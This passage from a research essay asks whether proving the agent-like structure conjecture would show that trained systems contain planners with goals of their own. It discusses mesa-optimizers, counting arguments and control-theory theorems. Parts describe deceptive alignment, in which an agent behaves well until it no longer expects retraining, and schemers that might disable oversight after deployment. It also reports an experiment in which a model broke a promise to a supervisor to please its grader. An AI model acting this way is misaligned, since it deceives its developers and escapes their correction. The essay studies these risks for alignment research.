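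*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this finding into a definition: a model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. The definition is meant to exclude cases where the model's future outputs are merely predictable. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos takes no planning.

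Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "accountant", a model must first produce "an". Only the largest model used "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the two smallest always used "a". The researchers found features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for the planned word. Switching these off made the successful models worse at producing "an". Multiplying them by five made failing models, including those with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, much better at it. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

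Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where models store an upcoming rhyme. They studied the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme from the internal values at the line break. They then replaced those values with values from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of completions, averaged over only five pairs of prompts. It almost never appeared in the largest Qwen and Llama models, which kept drawing on the last word of the first line.

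All three models held the information at the line break, but only Gemma used it there. Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Transferring the new rhyme through those heads alone made it appear in 57% of completions.

The conjecture as it stands wouldn't apply to these experiments, because completing a couplet doesn't really count as steering far-away parts of the world. But the experiments do show which kinds of theorem would help little. A theorem that guaranteed only that information is present, as the information bottleneck argument for internal models aims to do, could be true of all three models without showing which one used the information at the line break. Researchers also couldn't use any theorem to infer the location from the skill alone, because the models can all write rhymes but store the copy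 of the rhyme they use in different places.

### Good predictions without the expected model

Researchers can also expect too much structure when a model predicts well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the orbits of planets. It predicted them well but did not seem to have learned anything like Newton's law of gravity, which generates the orbits. When the researchers adapted the model to new physics tasks, it failed to apply Newtonian mechanics and behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb that worked only for particular tasks.

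This evidence comes from how the model behaved after further training, so it doesn't show directly what was inside. The model also predicts orbits rather than steering anything, so it isn't a counterexample to the conjecture. But anyone who searched for Newton's law inside it because it predicted orbits well would probably have wasted their time. A theorem could prevent this kind of mistake if it specified how varied a model's tasks must be before the model needs the underlying law.

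### When researchers find nothing

*Searching for Goals* describes a direct attempt to carry out Wentworth's proposal. The researchers trained a transformer with about 5 million parameters to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. They hoped to find the agent's current goal and replace it.

The probes could predict the agent's goal accurately, but so could probes given only the agent's observations, because the situation often makes the next sensible step obvious. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent had a separate internal representation of its goal. Adding the probes' patterns to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals.

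The researchers had more success with the weights. They retrained copies of the agent to do one thing, such as killing cows, then took the weights that had changed most and transplanted them into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original as good at the new task as the retrained copy. But each goal seemed to have its own set of weights, and the researchers found no common place where they could insert any goal. They concluded that the agent had reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-term planning that could be redirected.

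Here a theorem might have changed what the researchers did next. Their result could mean that the agent has no planner, or that it has one in a form their probes could not detect. If a theorem guaranteed that any agent with this one's score in Craftax contains a planner, they would have good reason to keep looking with other tools. Without such a theorem, it is reasonable to stop. But the theorem would have to apply at the score the agent reached. The design they used had the best known results in Craftax, but if those results are still far from perfect, a theorem about nearly perfect agents would give them no reason to continue.

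## Would a proof strengthen the argument that training produces systems with goals of their own?

Many alignment researchers worry that a planner found inside a trained model would be pursuing a goal nobody chose. The best-known argument for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which coined the word mesa-optimizer for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Scott Garrabrant co-wrote the paper, and about ten weeks later he asked the question that led to the conjecture.

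The argument has five steps:

1. Training selects models for how well they perform on a training objective.
2. On sufficiently varied tasks, good performance favors models that search internally for actions or plans.
3. The search has an objective, which it uses to rank what it finds.
4. That objective may differ from the training objective, because training checks what the model does and not why.
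5. A model whose objective differs may hide the difference until it no longer expects anyone to retrain it.

A proof of the agent-like structure conjecture would support step 2 and part of step 3, but no other step. Step 1 needs no theorem because it only describes what training is.

### From performance to search

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. Its designer did the searching. Since good performance alone doesn't show that a model is an optimizer in this sense, Hubinger and colleagues needed separate reasons to expect models to search.

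One reason is variety. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. There are N kinds of task, and each needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits of training to give the model the ability to do x bits of search for itself, and the rest of the training goes into tuning the model for particular tasks. Each kind of task then gets a total of

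(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Training has to spread its tuning over all N kinds of task, but the model can aim its whole search at the task in front of it.

For example, suppose it takes 50 bits of training to add one bit of internal search, which the parcel robot can use in every building. If the robot works in 10 buildings, the same 50 bits would provide 5 bits of tuning for each building, so tuning is the better use of them. If it works in 1,000 buildings, they would provide only 0.05 bits of tuning for each, so search is 20 times better.

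Another reason is compression. A general method for finding a path takes less space than a list of every turn through one long maze. If training favors short programs, it might produce the general method even if the model only sees one maze. A limit on running time instead favors ready-made rules, because they are quicker than a search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that their formula rests on questionable simplifications. They also thought that most networks in 2019 were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics.

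A proof would be better evidence for step 2 than either reason, because both reasons depend on how strongly training favors one kind of model over another, which is hard to find out. The bound Altair hopes for would apply to every policy that is short enough and performs well enough, regardless of how it arose. The Sokoban networks already show that training can produce a planner, and a theorem could show under what conditions training has to produce one.

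### From search to an objective

A planner has to prefer some plans to others, so a proof would show that the system has something that serves as an objective while it plans. Step 3 needs more, because the worry is about a system that pushes toward the same outcome in many situations, including new ones. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

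Wentworth's version of the conjecture wouldn't fill this gap. Its conclusion doesn't require the planner to receive the same goal twice. The parcel robot gets a new address with every parcel. Its goals may form a consistent pattern, such as delivering parcels quickly, but the testers would know this from its behavior before anyone proved anything about its structure.

### From an objective to the wrong one

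Step 4 is the main source of danger. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to find doors in training mazes where every door is red. Two equally good planners, one with the goal of reaching doors and one with the goal of reaching red things, would earn the same reward, so training can't separate them. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the first agent still goes to the doors, while the second goes to the red objects.

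Altair accepts the same point about his own formalism in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, noting that a policy that scores well on one utility function may be trying to increase a different but sufficiently similar one. His measure of agent structure does not depend on which outcomes a policy prefers. If two ideal planners differ only in their goals and both perform well enough to stay in the set, each scores 1, and the theorem holds for both.

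High performance does limit how different the goals can be. An agent that wants red things can come close to a perfect score only if reaching red things nearly always means reaching doors. But this limit follows from the performance, without the theorem, and it applies only to the tested environments.

The limit also applies only to what the agent does, so it wouldn't expose an agent that behaves well for an ulterior reason. Hubinger and colleagues call this possibility, which is step 5 of the argument, deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent moves around a small grid five times. The developers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible. They can modify it after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs,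 it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. An agent that understands this arrangement therefore does better by its own objective if it behaves well at first.

For this to happen, the agent must care about what happens after the next update to its parameters, know that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and expect the threat of modification to end. The conjecture implies none of these conditions. It does imply that the system has a world model, which an agent would need to understand its situation, but a model of some mazes needn't include the developers or the training process.

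### Counting arguments

The claim that a mesa-optimizer will probably have the wrong objective often depends on a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. Hubinger and colleagues reason this way about step 4. When many objectives fit the training data, only one of them is intended, so most mesa-optimizers that perform well will have some other objective.

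Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a similar argument in a report on scheming, which means deceiving people about one's goals to gain power later. The argument is that a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning the reward helps it pursue that goal. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version, in which the many ways to end up with a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

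Altair thinks such arguments are a good way to get at the core of the problem, but that someone eventually has to formalize them. He hopes that work on agent structure will provide the tools. A formal count needs a precise set of models, a rule for deciding which models have the property, and a weight for each model. His formalism has a set of policies and a measure of their length, but only a placeholder for agent structure and nothing to identify which goal a policy pursues.

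The theorem he hopes for would hold for every policy in the set, likely or not, so it would not itself be a counting argument. This would be an advantage, because the dispute over counting arguments is mostly about how much probability to assign to each possibility. Wentworth's version, in which a system very likely has a planner, does require assigning probabilities, and so does any claim about which goal is likely.

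### The dispute over counting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks Carlsmith's argument with a parody. A network that answers new problems correctly must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so by Carlsmith's reasoning, training should produce networks that memorize.

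They apply the parody to a network that other researchers had trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The number of functions that answer all 992 training problems correctly has more than 430 million digits, and the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for ordinary software to compute. Yet the trained network generalizes. An inability to represent functions that generalize badly doesn't explain this, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly and did no better than chance on new data.

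Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally likely if there is no reason to favor any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The rule gives each face of a die a probability of one sixth if the possibilities are the six faces, but it implies that the die should often end up balanced on a corner if the possibilities are all the angles at which it could come to rest.

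Evan Hubinger replied in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs, or the settings of a network's parameters, that compute them. Many programs or settings can compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them than complex ones do. For example, if a function needs only 500 bits of a 2,000-bit program, the other 1,500 can take any values, so about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ programs of that length compute it. A function that needs 501 bits has half as many. Giving every program equal weight therefore roughly halves a function's weight for each extra bit in its description.

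This reply deals with the parody because memorizing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, at roughly 14 bits each, while a program for addition can be far shorter. Vastly more programs therefore generalize than memorize. Belrose and Pope's second parody, in which memorizers are simpler because they can return a constant for every new problem, fails for the same reason, since such a memorizer must still store the 992 answers.

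The same weighting might still favor a bad goal. One commenter imagined a program containing the text "the goal is", followed by whatever happens to be in the computer's memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness as the goal, and nearly anything the memory might hold would be a bad goal. Another commenter asked what the counting adds once the weights are based on simplicity, and pointed to an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange objectives would also have fitted the new episodes.

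The experiment gives some support to each side. The agent learned the wrong objective when its training didn't rule it out, but a little well-chosen data corrected the problem. The same correction might not work on a deceptive agent, which would collect the coin wherever the developers put it. As the first commenter granted, an agent that plays this game is nowhere near capable of such deception.

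Belrose and Pope refute the version of the argument that treats all functions or all goals as equally likely. They don't refute Hubinger's version, but it depends on description lengths that nobody has measured. Belrose and Pope go too far when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming, and they discuss what training favors only briefly.

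Belrose also objected that training adjusts the parameters of a fixed-size network rather than choosing between programs of different lengths. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings instead, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) have since developed a way to do part of this. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, they estimate the chance that randomly chosen parameters would land close to a particular trained network and behave like it. This chance was smaller for networks that memorize than for networks that generalize, which fits Hubinger's claim about simple functions. But the method measures the region around one network at a time, so it doesn't give the total for all the networks that share a goal. Gradient descent also doesn't choose parameters at random.

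### Does a trained model have a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope also question whether trained models have goals in the sense the argument requires. They think a model learns many habits that are triggered by different contexts, and that people describe the resulting pattern as a goal. For goals to be more basic than behavior, the model would need something like a slot for a goal and a separate engine that can pursue whatever is in the slot. They consider this unlikely because an engine that general would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it was ever given a different one.

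A proof of the conjecture would matter most in this part of the dispute. Wentworth's planner, which takes in a goal and returns a plan, closely resembles the slot and engine that Belrose and Pope reject. If somebody proved that robust steering requires such a planner, their argument that training would avoid this structure because it is inefficient would fail for every system that meets the theorem's conditions. The proof would not affect their objection to the principle of indifference.

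Belrose and Pope also argue that an inner objective may have little to do with what a system achieves. Suppose a hospital asks a language model for surgical plans, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Even if the model proposed an enormous number of plans, they expect the system to find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than to blackmail anyone to avoid being sued.

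The hospital's system searches and has an explicit objective, so it fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. It probably isn't a planner in Wentworth's sense, since it can only choose among the plans the language model proposes. As with Stockfish, a proof of Wentworth's version would therefore help more than a proof that showed only search.

### Planner against heuristics, goal against goal

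A theorem about structure would settle little about goals, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose, as in Hubinger's version of the counting argument, that each extra bit of description halves the weight given to a model. Suppose also that a planner with the intended goal takes 1,050 bits to describe, and a bundle of heuristics that performs equally well takes 1,060. The planner is 10 bits shorter, so it is favored by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

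Another candidate is the same planner with a proxy goal, which produces the same behavior throughout training. If the proxy is 5 bits shorter than the intended goal, it is favored by 2⁵ to 1, or 32 to 1, and the chance of getting the intended goal is about 3%. If the proxy is 5 bits longer, the odds reverse and that chance is about 97%.

Suppose somebody proves that no bundle of heuristics can perform well enough to survive training. The 1,024 to 1 odds in favor of a planner then become a certainty. The theorem rules out neither of the two planners, so the odds between their goals stay at 32 to 1 in favor of whichever goal was favored before. Whichever goal that is, the chance of getting the intended one changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

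The number of proxies matters as well as their length. If there are 1,000 proxies and each is 5 bits longer than the intended goal, each has 1/32 of the intended goal's weight. Together they have about 31 times its weight, so the chance of getting the intended goal is again about 3%. Counting can therefore add to the argument from simplicity, because a developer could know that the intended goal was the most likely single outcome and still expect to get a different one.

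Hubinger and colleagues expect that several proxies will usually be simpler than the intended goal. Evolution, for example, selected people for spreading their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and avoiding pain, which they can sense directly. To care about genes instead, early humans would have needed an inborn description of DNA, because they couldn't have learned about it from their senses. A child who stubbed a toe would also have had to work out that this slightly reduced the chance of reproducing twenty years later. A proxy can therefore be shorter to describe and require less computation to pursue. A limit on running time might make planners less common, but make those that do appear more likely to pursue proxies.

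Training data can exclude a proxy by including a situation in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different actions. But the number of proxies to exclude can grow very quickly with the length of the intended goal's description. If that description takes 40 bits, there may be up to about a trillion goals with shorter descriptions. One good test can rule out many of them at once, as moving the coin did, but a theorem about structure does not help in choosing the test.

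### Which motivations does training select for?

The recent paper *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes which motivations survive training in terms of cognitive patterns, the parts of an AI system's thinking that drive its actions. A pattern is more likely to influence the deployed system if the actions it produces in training cause training to keep it. Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to that, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected so that they can use the resulting power for some other long-term goal. Kludges pursue a collection of proxies that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user.

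The best-adapted patterns of each kind produce the same behavior in training but could produce very different behavior afterwards. A schemer may try to disable oversight once deployed, while a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. A proof of the conjecture might rule out kludges that are only bundles of reflexes, but it wouldn't rule out a kludge with a planner whose goals are a jumble of proxies. It also wouldn't help distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer, since both plan. According to the post, the model also leaves out how AI systems might change their own motivations by reflecting on them, which could be the most important influence.

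For language models, description length might be the wrong basis for the weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the likely goals are those of characters the model learned from text, and a count of all possible goals would give far too much weight to goals that none of these characters have.

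Researchers can also test for particular motivations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model does what its developers intend or whatever it believes its grader, an automated process that scores its work, will reward. The two motives lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, while in the second copy's documents these preferences are reversed.

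They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor. In an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy 24%. In the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

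This is better evidence about step 4 than any count so far, because it shows a particular motive becoming stronger in a real training run. It doesn't show that the model contains a planner, and a proof that it did wouldn't have let anyone predict whether the model would follow the grader or the company's leaders. The experiment also doesn't settle step 5. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal. Either kind of model would break the promise when it believed the grader rewarded that. The two kinds might behave differently once they believed that no grader could affect them any longer, but that is much harder to test convincingly.

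## Do the theorems proved so far say anything about an agent's internals?

A proof of the agent-like structure conjecture would help interpretability researchers, or settle part of the dispute about goals, only if its conclusion were about what is inside a system. One objection is that any version someone manages to prove will have too weak a conclusion. Researchers have already proved several related theorems, and one can test each by checking whether its conclusion is true of a lookup table, which has no separate world model or planner. If it is, the theorem can't show that a system has either one.

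### The Good Regulator theorem

The oldest of these results is from Conant and Ashby (1970), who set out to prove in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that controlling a system well requires modelling it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis, since the brain is a regulator that keeps an organism alive.

They measured success by entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

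H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

An outcome that is certain has 0 bits of entropy, a fair coin toss has 1, and a choice among 32 equally likely strings has 5. An optimal regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible.

Suppose the weather is either cold or mild, and a heater can run on high or low. Running on high in cold weather and on low in mild weather always brings the room to 20 °C, so the temperature is certain. If the heater sometimes ran on low in cold weather, the room would sometimes be at 14 °C, and the heater could lower the entropy of the temperature by shifting towards whichever temperature was already more common. An optimal regulator therefore never produces two different outcomes from the same state of the system. If several actions produce the same outcome from that state, the regulator can drop all but one of them and do no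 worse. It then follows a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model.

This is a very weak definition. A wire that switches the heater to high whenever an outdoor sensor reads "cold" satisfies it. So does a heater that always runs on low, in a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference. Conant and Ashby also admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but they regard these as unnecessarily complex. One example is a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between two settings with the same effect. They knew that, with a claim like their title, one could "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". Garrabrant later saw the same danger in his own question.

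Wentworth (2021) argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper's title and summary are badly misleading. One of his objections is that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to infer. He shows that a similar argument works when the regulator has only incomplete data and tries to maximize expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator acts as if it first calculated how likely each state was, given the data, and chose its action from those probabilities alone.

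But it only acts *as if* it did this. The theorem applies to the rule that maps data to actions, and a lookup table that stores this rule satisfies the theorem just as well as a controller that calculates probabilities. This is why proofs of behavioral equivalence get no credit under Wentworth's rules for judging solutions to the conjecture.

### A doorstop with beliefs

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple machines that do their jobs with no apparent model inside. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefine "model" to reconcile these machines with the idea that every good regulator has a model.

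Suppose the parcel robot must never hit a shut door. An observer lists every combination of a controller state and a building state from which the robot will never hit one. When the controller is in a given state, the observer interprets it as believing that the building is in one of the states paired with that controller state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that the old belief and the reading leave open. Their proof needs hardly any assumptions, but it covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps.

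The theorem therefore applies to anything that does its job, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" that the world is in a state where the door stays open, whereas a detective's beliefs change with new clues. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the model may be trivial, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers must always start by building a model. They also say that the beliefs attributed to a system depend partly on the observer, and they present their work as part of an effort to formalize Dennett's intentional stance.

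This is an extreme case of what the objection predicts. The theorem covers every good regulator because it guarantees so little about each one.

### Forcing a model through a narrow memory

Wentworth instead repairs the theorem by adding assumptions until it constrains the regulator's internals. He splits the regulator's data into two parts that arrive at different times and penalizes the regulator for whatever it stores in between, which makes its memory an information bottleneck.

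For example, suppose a panel at the loading bay shows the parcel robot which of the building's four doors are open and then turns off. The robot receives an address an hour later, and until then it can keep only a note. What is the shortest note that would always let it take the best route?

If two readings of the panel imply the same thing about the doors, the best route to every address is the same after both, so the shortest note won't distinguish them. For example, if the panel also shows the time, the robot can leave it out. The robot does need different notes when two readings imply different things about the doors and the best route to at least one address differs as a result. With the same note for both, it would sometimes go the wrong way. So there is exactly one note for each state of belief about the doors. With 16 equally likely combinations of open and shut doors, the note takes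 4 bits.

Wentworth's theorem generalizes this. The memory must correspond one-to-one with the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that the early data justify assigning to each state of the system. It has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at more than one time, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- The regulator stores as little as it can while remaining optimal.
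- The later information can pose varied enough problems that any difference in the posterior matters for at least one of them.

The conclusion relies heavily on the last condition. If no address ever depended on the fourth door, the note would need only 3 bits and leave that door out.

This result is about internals, because it establishes what the memory must contain. But two lookup tables can satisfy it. One has a row for each reading of the panel and returns a 4-bit note. The other has a row for each combination of note and address and returns a route, so a building with 50 addresses needs 800 rows. Together they are optimal and store nothing unnecessary, yet neither searches for a route or predicts what would happen if the robot tried one. The note records which doors are open, while all the knowledge of how doors affect routes is in the second table.

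Wentworth's result applies to trained neural networks only if they meet its four conditions, and the condition that the memory holds nothing unnecessary is especially doubtful. One reader of his post went further and took it to be close to a proof that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments.

Nayebi's theorems about capable agents don't require an agent to make perfect decisions or have the smallest possible memory. The agent bets on what will happen if it takes certain actions. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets but leave the agent's memory in the same state. The agent must then make each bet with the same probability after both histories. If it makes one of the bets with probability p, it is wrong with probability p after one history and 1 − p after the other, which averages to one half if the histories are equally common.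 An agent that does much better than this must therefore be in different memory states after the two histories. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies an agent that has to work out which environment it is in from its own experience, so its memory must hold whatever it knows about the environment.

A lookup table passes this test too. It has to keep track of everything it has observed to find the right row, so its memory distinguishes every pair of histories. These theorems rule out an agent that performs well on such tasks while forgetting information it needs for them.

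### How much information does control require?

Instead of asking what a memory must distinguish, one can ask how much information a successful policy must use. Information theorists measure this by mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. For an initial state X and an action A, it is

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A),

where H(X | A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once you know the action. If the robot always takes the one open corridor out of four equally likely ones, its choice reveals which corridor is open, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If it chooses at random, the mutual information is 0.

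Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit on what a controller can do without such information. They stated it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave a new proof in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Let Y be the state after the action. Then

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A).

The left-hand side is how much the policy reduces the entropy of its environment. B is the largest reduction that any blind policy, one whose actions don't depend on the state, could achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

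The proof treats a policy that can see as a collection of blind ones. In the cases where the policy takes a particular action a, it does exactly what a blind policy that always takes a would do, so it can't reduce the entropy by more than B. Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B. Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), and therefore at least H(X | A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the inequality.

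A controller for a light switch can reach this limit. The light is on or off with equal probability, and the controller may flip the switch or leave it alone. Flipping it blindly removes no entropy, so B is 0. A controller that looks first can always leave the light off, removing 1 bit of entropy with 1 bit of information. If it misreads the light 11% of the time, it has about half a bit of information and removes about half a bit of entropy.

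### The five-bit guessing game

In other environments, the inequality guarantees much less than the policy uses. Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player types a string. If the two match, the computer displays 00000. Otherwise it displays the string it picked. The player tries to make the display as predictable as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than type a fixed string such as 11111. Two of the 32 starting strings then lead to 00000, and the entropy falls from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first bit can copy it and type 1s for the rest, so three starting strings lead to 00000. If the player sees two bits, five starting strings lead there.

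The theorem's guarantee also depends on B, which is 1 bit in this game. If the computer picks only 00000 or 11111, each half the time, a blind player achieves this reduction by typing 11111, which then always produces 00000.

| Bits the player sees | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Information guaranteed by the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0 |
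| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The bound is vacuous for a player who sees three bits or fewer, because B allows for the best possible starting distribution, which is not the one the player faced. The inequality would be false if we instead compared the player with a blind player in the same situation, though that comparison seems fairer. Suppose we change the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who sees which string it picked removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind player guesses wrong half the time and adds about 2.5 bits of entropy. The 1 bit of information therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits.

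Testers can sometimes get a better guarantee by choosing a different test. Suppose the computer in the original game picks only strings that end in 1. The player who sees the first four bits now guesses correctly every time and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the theorem guarantees at least 3 bits of information, though the true figure is still 4.

The game also shows that a player can have information without skill. A player who sees all five bits and types the opposite of each has 5 bits of mutual information with the computer's string, but never matches it and so removes no entropy.

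A good score implies that the player's internals can carry information about the string from the screen to the keyboard. But five wires that copy each bit across would win every game without any memory, let alone a world model.

### From predictable outcomes to chosen ones

Entropy is also a poor measure of success at a goal. If the parcel robot never leaves the loading bay, its results are perfectly predictable, so by this measure it does as well as a robot that always delivers.

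Suppose exactly one of two corridors is open each day, with equal probability, and the only outcomes are "delivered" and "not delivered". A robot that always delivers turns 1 bit of uncertainty about the corridors into a certain outcome. So does a blind robot that stays at the loading bay, which never delivers. B is therefore 1 bit, and Touchette and Lloyd's inequality doesn't imply that the successful robot uses any information.

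In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail extended the inequality to cover goals. The extension scores a policy by how far its outcomes are from a target distribution, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two match. If the target is for one outcome always to happen, and the policy achieves it with the same probability in every situation, the divergence is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. The divergence is 1 bit for a 50% chance of success and 2 bits for a 25% chance.

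A policy that always achieves its goal must have at least as much mutual information with its environment as the smallest loss possible for a blind policy. In the building with two corridors, the best blind robot tosses a coin and has a loss of 1 bit, so the robot that always delivers must use at least 1 bit, and it uses exactly 1. For policies that sometimes fail, a correction in the theorem weakens the guarantee.

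The blind policy here faces the same situations as the policy it is compared with, unlike Touchette and Lloyd's baseline. Without this change, simply replacing entropy with expected utility in their inequality doesn't work. Suppose the task is to type an unknown password. A blind policy that always types the same string gets the maximum score if the baseline can be calculated for the case where that string is the password, so no sighted policy can beat it.

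The extension also covers goals that call for unpredictability. A poker player who always makes the same move with the same hand is easy to exploit, so the target in some situations is a mixture of moves. The fellow also describes how to calculate the best blind loss from the goal and how the environment works, without examining the policy. The fellow had significant help with the proofs from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so an independent check would be useful.

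The extension brings the premise closer to the conjecture's, since steering towards a target is closer to what people mean by agency than making things predictable. The conclusion is no closer, because a table with two rows, one for each corridor, also uses 1 bit and always delivers.

### Two hundred bits about an environment

The information in these examples is about the current state, such as which corridor is open today. A world model must also capture how the environment responds to actions. Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Alex Altair measure this second kind of information in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*.

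The environment has n states, and the agent can take any of m actions in each. Every action leads to each possible next state with some probability, and these transition probabilities fully describe the environment. The agent always sees the current state, has no memory and never acts at random, so its policy is a list of n actions, one for each state, and there are mⁿ possible policies. An observer starts by treating all possible values of the transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy earns the most reward. How much has the observer learned about the environment?

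An optimal policy for an environment with n states and m actions carries exactly n log₂ m bits, which is 200 bits for 100 states and 4 actions. The result holds for any reward that depends on the state, provided at least two states have different rewards. It also holds whether the agent maximizes its total reward over a fixed period, its long-run average reward or a total that discounts later rewards (apart from some cases that last only one step).

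The proof depends on every policy being optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For any environment in which turning left at a certain junction is best, there is a matching one in which left and right have exchanged effects and everything else is the same, so turning right is best. This exchange pairs up environments without changing the volume they occupy. Enough exchanges can turn any policy into any other, so all policies have equal shares. Most of the remaining proof shows that ties between policies are rare enough to ignore. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information.

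The 200 bits are a small part of what there is to know about the environment. Each of the 400 combinations of state and action has 100 transition probabilities that must add up to 1, so 99 of them can vary freely. That makes 39,600 free parameters, or 198 for every bit in the policy. We can learn from the policy which action is best in each state, but not what would happen if the agent tried another one, which a world model is meant to predict.

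Two hundred bits is also exactly the size of the policy written out as a lookup table, with 100 rows of 2 bits each, so a policy of this kind couldn't carry more information than that about anything. The theorem shows that every bit of the table reflects something about the environment. Because the theorem measures the lookup table itself, a lookup table satisfies it.

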